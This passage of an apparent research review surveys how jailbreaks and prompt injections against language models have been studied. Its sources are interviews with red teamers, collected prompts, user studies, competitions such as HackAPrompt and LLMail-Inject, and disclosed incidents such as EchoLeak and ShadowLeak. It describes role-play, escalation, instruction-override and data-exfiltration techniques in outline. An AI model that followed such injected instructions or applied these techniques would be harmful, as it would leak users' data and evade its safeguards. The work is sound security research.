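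Prompts also show little about why an attacker changed course. One participant had learned that once the model put werewolves into a story, it would never return to the original subject, so he undid his steps until the werewolves were gone. Another had tried several approaches to the paper clip problem before finding one that worked. Experienced attackers develop an intuition for what to try, and one claimed to be able to judge quickly which techniques would work. The researchers compare this skill to that of designers, who revise their plans as they work.

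The interviews also showed that attacks have no natural end, so people stop when the output seems good enough. Professionals usually wanted to find a way in which the model failed, while hobbyists often wanted the model to obey, so two people could give the same model the same prompt and disagree about whether the attack had succeeded. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it.

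Attackers sometimes can't tell whether they have succeeded. For example, a chatbot asked for its hidden instructions may make some up. One participant avoided this problem by writing the hidden instructions himself, including an answer the model was supposed to keep secret, so he could check whether the model had revealed it.

Interviews also have weaknesses, because people describe their reasons as neater than they were and may behave differently when a researcher is watching. The live demonstrations reduce the first problem but probably worsen the second.

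### Why the study contains so few numbers

Inie and colleagues mostly don't report exactly how many participants expressed a view. They use "most" for more than 14 people, "many" or "several" for seven to 13, "some" for four to six and "few" for two or three. They argue that nobody can meaningfully measure how many people thought or felt something, or how strongly. They also point out that they were trying to discover ways of attacking models, so a method belongs in the taxonomy even if only one person uses it.

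The researchers deliberately chose the most active posters, so the share of them who used role play would be weak evidence of how common it was among attackers in general. Participants also answered somewhat different questions, so someone who never mentioned a technique may have used it every day.

The drawback is that readers cannot tell how much evidence supports each technique, which may have come from ten people or from a single remark. The participant numbers next to the quotations help a little, and they show that a few people, especially participants 10 and 13, supplied a large share of the examples.

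### How far the findings reach

Two of the five defining characteristics, that red teaming is non-malicious and that it is manual, depend heavily on whom the researchers chose to interview. They looked for people who openly shared their attacks, and these people predictably described themselves as harmless. The researchers admit that participants would be unlikely to confess to a crime, but say that they were studying open sharing and that red teaming is non-malicious by definition. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it leaves open whether criminals use the same strategies. The process was manual partly because the researchers wanted to study people who wrote their own prompts, although automated attacks already existed.

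A later survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), suggests who the interviews missed. Of roughly 900 users, 13.4 percent had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2 percent to explore its abilities and limits, and 13.2 percent to get specific information. The first two motives match the interviews well. The third is almost absent from the interview study's final account, although "motivation: answers" was one of the original 265 tags. People who only want an answer that the chatbot refuses to give have little reason to post about it, so a study that recruits active posters will tend to miss them.

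The great majority of interviewees were also men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part. They suggest this could be related to research in which women reported less interest in tinkering with technology. The imbalance was smaller in the survey, where 16 to 19 percent of men and 5 to 9 percent of women gave each of the three motives. From these figures, I estimate that women made up about 17 to 28 percent of the people who gave each motive.

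 In the interview study, two of the 28 participants identified themselves as women, one as not male, and one did not give a gender.

The study also covers an early period, when participants attacked chatbots, mostly by typing messages. They said little about assistants that read email or operate other software. By the time the article came out, many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models, partly because attackers had shared them so openly. The researchers expected this and warn that techniques usually become outdated sooner than strategies.

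One participant's predictions illustrate the difference. He repeated another person's observation that classic prompt injection seemed to fail against an Anthropic model, and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. He also expected blunt commands to disregard the rules to stop working sooner than attacks that exploit ambiguity about what is appropriate. Particular wordings did stop working, but prompt injection continued to work. In the October 2025 test of twelve defenses, persistent attackers got past most of them.

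### Do later taxonomies confirm this one?

Inie and colleagues write that later taxonomies "only confirm and support" their findings, and that most of the categories in those taxonomies overlap with their own. For example, they match the spelling-based techniques in Rao and colleagues' linguistic scheme to the language family in their own taxonomy, and Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques to their own persuasion strategy.

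The overlap supports the use of interviews, since 28 of them in two months turned up most of the broad approaches that researchers later described using collected prompts, competitions and social science. But "confirm" is too strong, because the researchers matched categories by their descriptions and do not report sorting the same attacks under both schemes to see whether the categories agreed. Changes of spelling are only a small part of the language family, and Zeng and colleagues list 40 persuasion techniques, while the interviews produced three. One of the five works cited as examples is an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, which does not sort attacks by strategy, so agreement with it would mean little.

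The taxonomies were probably not independent either, because anyone who wrote one in 2023 could read the jailbreaks that the participants and their friends had posted.

A harder test would be to look for attacks that fit nowhere in the taxonomy. Some programs search for strings of characters that make a model comply, and these strings can look like nonsense. They have no obvious place among the 12 strategies, and the definition excludes them because nobody writes them by hand. The lack of a category for indirect injection, such as instructions that arrive by email, is a less serious gap. The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker does with the text, and an email can use any of the same strategies.

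### Later interviews with red teamers

Later researchers interviewed people in more formal settings, and their findings challenge several parts of the 2025 definition. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. Many of the interviews took place in the second half of 2023, when companies and governments had adopted the term "red teaming" but practitioners still disagreed about what it covered.

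Some security professionals thought that much of the new activity should not be called red teaming. One of them, identified as Will in the report, described it as a scan for ordinary problems that developers should have dealt with before release. Will thought red teams exist to find what an organization's normal procedures do not cover. Another practitioner asked who had built a model, what it would be connected to and whether someone could swap it for another, none of which a tester can learn by typing prompts. Singh and colleagues treat the interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski as an example of a more permissive approach. They think such grassroots efforts fall short of a realistic security test but help people work out what red teaming should be.

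Practitioners also had trouble defining failure. One suggested that a model has failed if a human would say its output should not have happened, a standard that makes every result depend on someone's judgment. At one event, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made an image generator produce harmful pictures, including racist stereotypes. Singh and colleagues conclude that red teaming does not necessarily require attacks, in which case a taxonomy of attacks covers only part of what red teamers find.

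Work inside companies was much less playful than the early jailbreaking scene. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. They recruited through social networks and snowball sampling, and only two participants were women. Two coders developed 266 codes and grouped them into 31 categories.

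Red teaming often began after developers had finished the software, when fixing a serious fault was expensive. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win. Another participant's team found that it could interrupt the sensors behind a weather prediction system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

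Employers also decided what the testers looked for. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A social media company divided its keyword list among four people, who discussed only the words assigned to them. Attacks collected from such a team would mostly reflect the list. Knowing how a model was trained could also narrow the search. One participant thought that red teamers with this knowledge tended to look for faults where the developers had already built defenses.

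In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One did use ChatGPT to produce many versions of a piece of misinformation for testing. Participants also described the strain of viewing violent or pornographic material, usually without professional support from their employers. Managers at one company gradually moved the work of checking pornographic output from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Curiosity and fun do little to explain why people in these jobs keep attacking models.

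The idea that red teaming is manual is least accurate for people who build test datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of them. The researchers identified 107 suitable people from public datasets and papers, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. Twelve of the interviewees had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the findings mainly describe academic work.

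Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search problem. They wanted efficient ways to search the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. They judged their work by how often attacks succeeded, how much of the space they covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two saw red teaming as detecting bad content, and one of them defined it as using one language model to attack another. A participant with a background in machine learning disliked rewriting prompts because it seemed to contribute little technically. Participants in the first interview study had considered such rewriting central to red teaming.

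Many of these datasets cannot represent everything the early attackers did. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and the test ends with the model's answer. Escalation takes several turns because each request builds on the previous answer, so a single-turn dataset contains no examples of it, however often people use it in practice.

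## What do collected prompts, user studies and competitions add?

Interviews reach people who are willing to talk about their attacks. Other researchers have studied attacks directly, collecting them from websites, chat logs, user studies and competitions with cash prizes. These collections are much larger than any interview study, so researchers can count what is in them. But their contents depend heavily on why people wrote the prompts. Someone seeking attention on Reddit has little reason to write the same thing as someone competing for $5,000.

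### Prompts that people posted

Jailbreak Chat was a website where users posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT and voted on how well they worked. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues took 78 prompts from it that spring. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They compared their results, revised the categories and sorted again until they agreed on ten patterns in three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of a request but keeps the forbidden question. "Attention shifting" changes the task as well, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. "Privilege escalation" is meant to make the model drop its restrictions altogether.

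Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts. Liu and colleagues think this is because pretending is easy, whereas an attack that uses translation requires knowledge of two languages. That is plausible, but users of the site could also copy each other, so a few successful role-playing prompts may have had many imitators. By contrast, the published counts imply that seven of the ten patterns each come from three prompts or fewer, and that translation comes from just one. The 89.5 percent success rate for translation is therefore that of a single prompt.

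Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, searched much more widely, gathering 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags or the forum where the prompt appeared. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.925 out of a maximum of 1.

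The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by how similar their text was. They measured the Levenshtein distance between every pair of prompts, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm found 131 clusters of linked prompts. About 91 percent of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers read and named the 11 largest.

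These groups are families of related texts rather than kinds of attack, so prompts that use the same trick in different words will usually end up in different groups. The names also mix properties, since "Virtualization" describes a method and "Toxic" describes the kind of answer requested. But the groups are very useful for tracing how attacks spread. The best-known family, in which the model plays a character with no rules, appeared on Reddit in January 2023, reached other forums about a month later and stopped spreading after October.

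Both collections are now mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 largest groups on successive versions of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate fell from 68.5 percent on the March 2023 version to 10.3 percent on the November version. The collection also shows that a prompt's popularity is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. A sample of prompts from the smaller groups succeeded 64.4 percent of the time on the March version, almost as often as prompts from the largest groups.

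### Prompts that people kept to themselves

Chat logs include people who only want an answer, a group the early interviews mostly missed. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large public sets of chatbot conversations, whose users nobody had specifically asked to attack anything. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as harmful, tried each message on a model with only light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer.

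They read roughly 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to label those tactics across the whole set and define any new ones it found. This produced 105,438 tactics, many of them duplicates in different words. To merge the duplicates, the researchers converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and combined definitions with similar embeddings. This left 5,688 clusters. The tactics they considered new included adding a disclaimer to the harmful content and blaming the model in advance for refusing.

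The count of 5,688 depends partly on how similar two definitions had to be before the researchers merged them. It also depends on what they were counting. Their procedure counts the tactics inside each prompt, and it found 510 clusters in just 666 jailbreak templates from an older collection. Shen and colleagues counted families of whole prompts, and sorted 1,405 prompts into 131 groups. Finding thousands of tactics is good evidence that users are inventive, but nobody could label attacks by hand with a list that long.

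### Why two careful teams get different categories

A person grouping prompts manually, by contrast, can recognize the same idea in very different wordings, but can read only a limited number of prompts and has to decide which differences matter. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, grouped 448 prompts from forums, websites and code repositories by hand. Three researchers drafted categories independently and agreed on a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Two coders then applied it with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.873).

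Yu and colleagues found five categories and ten patterns, but not the same ten patterns that Liu and colleagues had found. For example, Liu and colleagues classify a prompt that invokes a special unrestricted mode as privilege escalation, while Yu and colleagues classify it as simulating another AI, their largest category, with 218 prompts. Yu and colleagues also put prompts that combine several methods into a separate category, whereas Liu and colleagues give such prompts several labels.

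A high kappa means that two people apply the same codebook in the same way, but another team might have written a different codebook. So if one study finds that 97 percent of jailbreaks involve pretending and another finds that about half simulate an AI, the difference may come from the codebooks rather than from a change in what attackers do.

### A user study that recorded the failures

Yu and colleagues also watched people try to invent jailbreaks. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth and gave each a $15 gift card. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10, and the researchers called them novices and the rest experts. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, and participants could try as often as they liked.

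The recordings include failed attempts that nobody would post. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. None of these requests worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

Experts were more likely to get a detailed story in the end, but most of them imitated well-known jailbreaks, even copying the characters' names. Novices' prompts were more varied. Some presented the request as a way of protecting people from harm, a pattern that Yu and colleagues had not found in their 448 collected prompts. Everyone who tried this pattern got at least one detailed answer, which is the best evidence in the study that online collections miss some attack patterns. However, the pattern may suit this task unusually well, since wanting to recognize fake news is a believable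 reason for asking to see some.

Participants had to make each request in a separate conversation, so the study could not capture attempts to lead the model step by step toward the story. A survey respondent later suggested this approach, but when the researchers tried it briefly, the model began to refuse partway through. The attackers interviewed in 2022 were familiar with such escalation, but a taxonomy based only on these sessions would omit it. The study also provides weaker evidence about skilled attackers than the word "expert" suggests, because participants rated themselves and few chose 8 or higher.

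### Competitions and the behavior they reward

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition with $37,500 in prizes, attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges. In each, entrants attacked a small application, such as a translation bot, running on whichever of three models they chose. They had to make the application output either a fixed, harmless phrase or a secret key hidden in its instructions.

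The score for a successful prompt of |p| tokens, on a challenge of difficulty *d* (from 1 to 10), was

*d* × (100,000 − |p|),

and doubled if the target was ChatGPT. A prompt of 500 tokens therefore lost only half a percent for its length, while choosing ChatGPT doubled the score. Entrants responded as you would expect. They tried about 277,000 prompts on ChatGPT and 56,000 on GPT-3, although GPT-3 was the default and the organizers had expected it to be the most popular. The third model, FLAN, had a separate cash prize and received about 228,000.

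Schulhoff and colleagues used a fixed target phrase because a computer could check it and because they didn't want to generate harmful content. This choice also influenced how people attacked. The output had to match the phrase exactly, but ChatGPT tended to keep adding text after it. One team got around this by making the input so long that the model had no room to continue. The organizers list this as a new technique, called context overflow, and it raised scores considerably. It solves a problem created by the competition's rules, since an extra sentence at the end wouldn't matter to someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

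The harmless target phrase probably also left a gap in the categories. Safety training doesn't train a model to refuse such a phrase, so entrants had little need for persuasion. This may partly explain why the HackAPrompt scheme has no class for social engineering, an omission that Damianakis and Psounis criticize. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that forcing a model to produce an exact phrase resembles forcing it to send an exact command to a software tool. I think this argument defends the competition well as a test of prompt injection, but is weak if the results are used to describe jailbreaks.

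The scheme has 29 techniques, only some of which came from the competition. The researchers collected techniques from earlier papers, removed duplicates, added new ones that entrants had used and chose one definition for each. They also recorded how the techniques are related. Typos are a kind of obfuscation, for example, while a "special case" attack contains a simple instruction. This structure describes real prompts well, since nearly all of them combined several instructions. But the categories overlap, which Damianakis and Psounis also criticize.

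GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the prompts into these techniques, and its labels matched the researchers' about 75 percent of the time. Apart from simple and compound instructions, the most common technique was telling the model to ignore its instructions, according to the paper's text, or continuing the text the model had been given, according to the caption of the paper's chart.

HackAPrompt also shows that a collection that leaves out most failed attempts can make attacks on these models look far more successful than they are. Entrants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting their best ones. The attack worked in 83.2 percent of the 41,596 submitted prompts, but in only 7.7 percent of the 560,161 prompts in the practice area.

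A later competition, LLMail-Inject, was closer to a real application. Entrants sent an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not requested. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past a defense and trigger the email tool with the right contents. Entrants knew which defenses they faced and learned which of these steps had worked, but they could not see the assistant's answers.

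The attempts included 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 triggered the tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those, or 1.4 percent of all the prompts, also got past the defense. Entrants faced no penalty for failed attempts, so they could experiment freely, and an attacker needs only one email that works. The 1.4 percent success rate therefore does not mean that such an assistant is 98.6 percent safe.

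The rules again affected what people wrote. Prizes depended on difficulty and on who solved a level first. In the second phase, the organizers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so entrants had to find new ones. This made the collection more varied, but the second phase doesn't show the mix of methods that attackers would have chosen on their own.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten and revise a list of techniques after each batch. The final list had 12 families, including false authority, forged summaries and social pressure. Because the model read only successful attacks, the list could not include a method that the defenses always stopped, however many people tried it.

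The researchers also clustered the collection with two standard algorithms. The first sorted every prompt into one of 500 clusters, a number the researchers had to choose in advance. The second, which leaves out prompts that resemble no group, found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts unsorted. Neither cluster count is the true number of attack types, and the large unsorted remainder suggests that many prompts have no close match.

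### A red-teaming challenge in Italian

For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller challenge at Sapienza University of Rome and published the labeled conversations. Forty-eight students on a master's course in AI and robotics each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a fairly small model that the university had trained on Italian and English text. They worked mostly in Italian and could send several messages in a row, which earlier collections often did not allow or record.

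The researchers divided the students into groups and set nine tasks:

- **Attacks on data:** eliciting gender bias, eliciting ethnic bias, and obtaining private information.
- **Attacks on the model:** obtaining information that could cause physical harm, obtaining information that could cause other harm, and making the model state falsehoods.
- **Attacks on infrastructure:** breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, revealing a secret word, and revealing parts of the system prompt.

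The challenge produced 1,364 conversations, with about three attacking messages in each. Giarrusso and colleagues labeled them by hand, using a taxonomy they had compiled from earlier ones and refined with what they saw in the challenge. The taxonomy has three levels, with seven families at the top, and sorts attacks by how they get past the model's safeguards. Most conversations received several labels.

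| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an imaginary setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or makes the task complicated | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
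| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises or gradually worse material | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses trigger texts that a program had found | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Simply asks | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
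| All conversations | | 1,364 | 185 | 13.6% |

The last two categories are outside the seven families. "Data poisoning" here refers only to the conversation, not to training data.

Impersonation was the most common family, at 51 percent of conversations. It corresponds roughly to pretending, which Liu and colleagues found in 97 percent of their prompts, but part of the difference comes from how the categories are defined. Liu and colleagues count telling the model to take responsibility for its own answers as pretending, while Giarrusso and colleagues put it under goal conflict. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that 62 of their 78 prompts used this technique.

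Simply asking worked less often than any family of techniques, so the techniques probably helped. But I would not rely on the order of the families. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty (the success rate for breaking the arbitrary rule was 48 percent), so a family could look effective because students used it on an easy task. The conversations are also not independent. Each student produced 28 on average, and the researchers describe them as branches, which suggests that some share their opening messages. The samples for particular techniques are even smaller. The most effective pair, mixing harmless goals with harmful ones and planting a misleading opening, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations.

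Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy could help a model detect jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks, leaving out the infrastructure tasks because malicious intent was harder to judge there. GPT-5 had to name the jailbreak technique or answer that the conversation was benign. It recognized 60 attacks (65.9 percent) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0 percent) with it. With the taxonomy, it recognized 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed two it had previously recognized, a split that would be unlikely if the taxonomy made no difference.

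The improvement is real, but it may not reflect better judgment. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100 percent. Reading a long list of jailbreak techniques could have just made GPT-5 more suspicious. To find out, the researchers would have had to include harmless conversations, especially ones with role play or fiction. They consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks because a false alarm only blocks a harmless request. But most users are not attackers, and a filter that often blocks them would be of little use.

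In another test, GPT-5 had to identify which techniques an attacker had used. Its average recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, was slightly higher when it had the taxonomy, rising from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 at the next level down. This small gain is hard to interpret because the taxonomy also gave GPT-5 the right names to use. Without it, GPT-5 described techniques in its own words, and the researchers had to match its descriptions to their categories. Either way, GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the families, so it could not have replaced the human labelers.

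### What the collections leave out

The number of prompts a challenge receives can be misleading without the reasons behind it. In HackAPrompt, two of the later challenges received relatively few prompts. Entrants told the organizers that one was easy, while the results showed that the other, which allowed only emojis, was so hard that nobody solved it.

Most collections also leave out failed prompts. Yu and colleagues removed prompts that forum users had voted down, and *WildTeaming at Scale* excludes prompts that did not work on the test model. These filters were sensible ways to remove junk, but they make it impossible to calculate how often a technique fails or to notice techniques that people often try without success.

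Few collected prompts are in languages other than English. Giarrusso and colleagues found no earlier dataset that combined Italian, conversations of several turns and labels for jailbreak techniques. Where other languages do appear, attackers are often using them to evade restrictions. Some HackAPrompt entrants used Chinese characters to get around a filter that separated the letters of their input, and Yu and colleagues list answering in an unusual language as a jailbreak pattern. Someone using a taxonomy based on English prompts could therefore mistake an Italian speaker's ordinary request in their own language for an attempt at disguise.

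Finally, some attackers try to keep their prompts private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post their prompts publicly, so that the prompts would escape detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers could trace it only because it eventually leaked. Competitions are unlikely to attract these attackers, since entrants have to disclose their methods, and a method that works on a real product may be worth more than the prize.

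| Evidence | Who produces it, and why | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Attackers willing to talk | Why do people attack models, and how do they decide what to try next? |
| Prompts from websites and forums | People who want to share or be noticed | Which attacks were popular, when did they appear and how did they spread? |
| Chat logs | Ordinary users who want an answer | Which methods do people use when they have no audience? |
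| User studies | Paid volunteers with a set task | What do beginners try first, how often do they fail and does experience help? |
| Open competitions | Skilled entrants who want prizes | What can motivated people achieve against a known target and known defenses? |
| Classroom challenges | Students with limited time | Which methods do people combine over several messages, and how often does each succeed on the same model? |

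## What do records of real attacks add?

Forums and competitions attract people who are willing to share their methods. Someone who steals a company's files through its email assistant has good reason to keep quiet, so the evidence has to come from whoever notices the attack or finds the flaw first. Most public records describe attacks that researchers demonstrated on deployed products, and records of confirmed victims are much harder to find.

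### Flaws that researchers disclosed

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email draw private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-documented cases. Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace its history in *EchoLeak*. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The public learned of it on June 11. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

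Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection took data out of a production system, but this happened only in the researchers' own tests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it into a link. The user had to click the link for that attack to work, so the new part of EchoLeak was that it needed no click.

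*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email could make the agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an outsider. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the outgoing request might not appear in any log kept by the user's browser or employer. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users, but a victim would have had little chance of noticing one.

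Damianakis and Psounis collected thirteen incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Besides EchoLeak, they include these six.

| Disclosed | Route | Target | Possible effect | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Message in a public channel | Slack's AI assistant | Leak of data from private channels | PromptArmor |
| October 2024 | PDF file | Anthropic's Claude, operating a computer | Destructive command | HiddenLayer |
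| August 2025 | Text on Reddit | Perplexity's Comet browser | Account takeover | Brave |
| August 2025 | Comment in source code | GitHub Copilot | Attacker's code runs on the developer's computer | Rehberger |
| February 2026 | Web page | The agent OpenClaw | Lasting control of the agent | HiddenLayer |
| February 2026 | Issue posted on GitHub | GitHub Copilot in an online workspace | Theft of an access token | Orca Security |

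Outside researchers found all thirteen. Most of them work for security companies, and Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet, so they have commercial reasons to choose well-known products and look for dramatic effects. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that the set is small and biased toward systems connected to tools.

Each incident involves at most three of the six PIAtlas classes, which sort attacks by how the text is built, and every incident involves the class for manipulating instructions directly. In many of them, the attackers were clever mainly in how they delivered the text, such as by hiding it from people while leaving it readable to the model. A taxonomy that ignores delivery would therefore place some of these incidents close together even though a defender would have to fix quite different things.

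### What the official records leave out

Software companies and researchers register publicly known flaws in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a unique number. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. Its description, which GCVE (2025) reproduces in a public database, is a single sentence about "AI command injection" that allows an attacker to disclose information over a network, and it doesn't mention email.

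The record for the GitHub Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, is even less helpful. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a command injection (an old category of software flaw) that lets an attacker run code. The words "prompt injection" appear only in the web address of a linked blog post. A researcher who searched the descriptions for prompt injections would miss both this flaw and EchoLeak.

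Published records can also make it hard to tell two flaws apart. In October 2025 Microsoft published a record for another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-59252. In the copy reproduced by GCVE (2025), it has the same title as EchoLeak's record and a nearly identical description. You can't tell from the two records whether the attacks had anything in common beyond the product.

The category in a record can also change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of EchoLeak's record from August 2025, lists the flaw as command injection, while the current record uses a broader category for injection in general. A count of command injections would therefore depend on which version was used, even though the flaw is the same.

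EchoLeak has two severity scores: Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores treat the attack as easy, requiring no action by the user and causing a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts a small loss of integrity and damage beyond the vulnerable component. The same ambiguity made the email attack hard to sort by type of damage.

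Both records list exploitation as "none". The US cybersecurity agency CISA made that entry within three days of publication for EchoLeak and within one day for the GitHub Copilot flaw, and neither entry has a later date. The entries are good evidence that nobody knew of an attack at the time, but weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

### Case studies, incident databases and bounties

The case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contain more detail, because they match each step of an attack to a technique. But they include demonstrations as well as real attacks. *MITRE ATLAS™* (2025), a directory entry on civictech.guide, describes the catalogue as based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups.

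Each ATLAS case study has a field for the "actor". In the entries cited by Damianakis and Psounis for the Slack and OpenClaw cases, the actors are PromptArmor and HiddenLayer, the companies that found the flaws. Someone who counts attackers from this field without checking who the actors are could wrongly conclude that security companies are among the most active attackers of AI systems.

The dates on which cases were added also need careful reading. ATLAS added the OpenClaw case three days after the incident and the Slack case more than fourteen months after. In a May 2025 post, Trend Micro put the number of case studies accepted since 2020 at only 31, and EC-Council later counted 57. MITRE changed how it collects cases between the two counts, so the increase doesn't show that attacks nearly doubled. Cunningham reports that MITRE made it easier for outsiders to submit cases and began releasing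 updates monthly. Companies also like to contribute. Trend Micro called its own case study a major milestone in a post about its efforts to improve customers' security.

AI incident databases record harms rather than flaws, so they include accidents and miss attacks that nobody noticed or that did no visible damage. Their entries also depend on what the original reporter wrote down, the same problem that left some of OWASP's incidents unclassified.

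Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, could produce much better records. A program can require the exact text, the model's version and proof of the result before paying. It can also ask finders to classify the attack. 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* has three levels (category, strategy and technique) and is based on the interview study.

0din's definitions could cause confusion, however, because they allow a strategy to involve a goal, such as exposing bias or testing a model's limits. A report's strategy label could then reflect either what the finder wanted or what the finder did. Payment also affects what people look for, as prizes do in competitions, and a thief who can profit from a flaw has less reason to report it. Bounties therefore provide good evidence of what skilled people can do to a product, but little evidence of what criminals have done.

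### Searching the web for planted instructions

Outsiders can search for indirect injections on public web pages, because attackers have to publish the instructions they want AI systems to read there. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The study searched for known textual signs of injection, validated the matches, and found 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on roughly one page in 120,000. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

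Most of these injections are copies. The researchers grouped them by shared words and found 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 percent of instances. The most common template appears 3,504 times, while 144 appear only once. The figure of 15,387 therefore measures how often people have pasted a text, and is a poor guide to how many people are inventing attacks or how many methods they use.

To find out what the injections were for, the researchers grouped them by meaning. Two people then reviewed each group independently and derived categories from what they saw. An injection could fall into several categories, so the counts below add up to more than the total number of injections.

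| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

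Khodayari and colleagues call disruption an offensive aim and data protection a defensive one, but judging by the host counts, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts have injections of both kinds. The most likely explanation is that many site owners tell AI systems to produce nonsense so that they won't collect the site's contents. The same text can then count as both an attack on the AI system and a defense of the website, and readers may not be able to tell from the wording alone which the owner intended.

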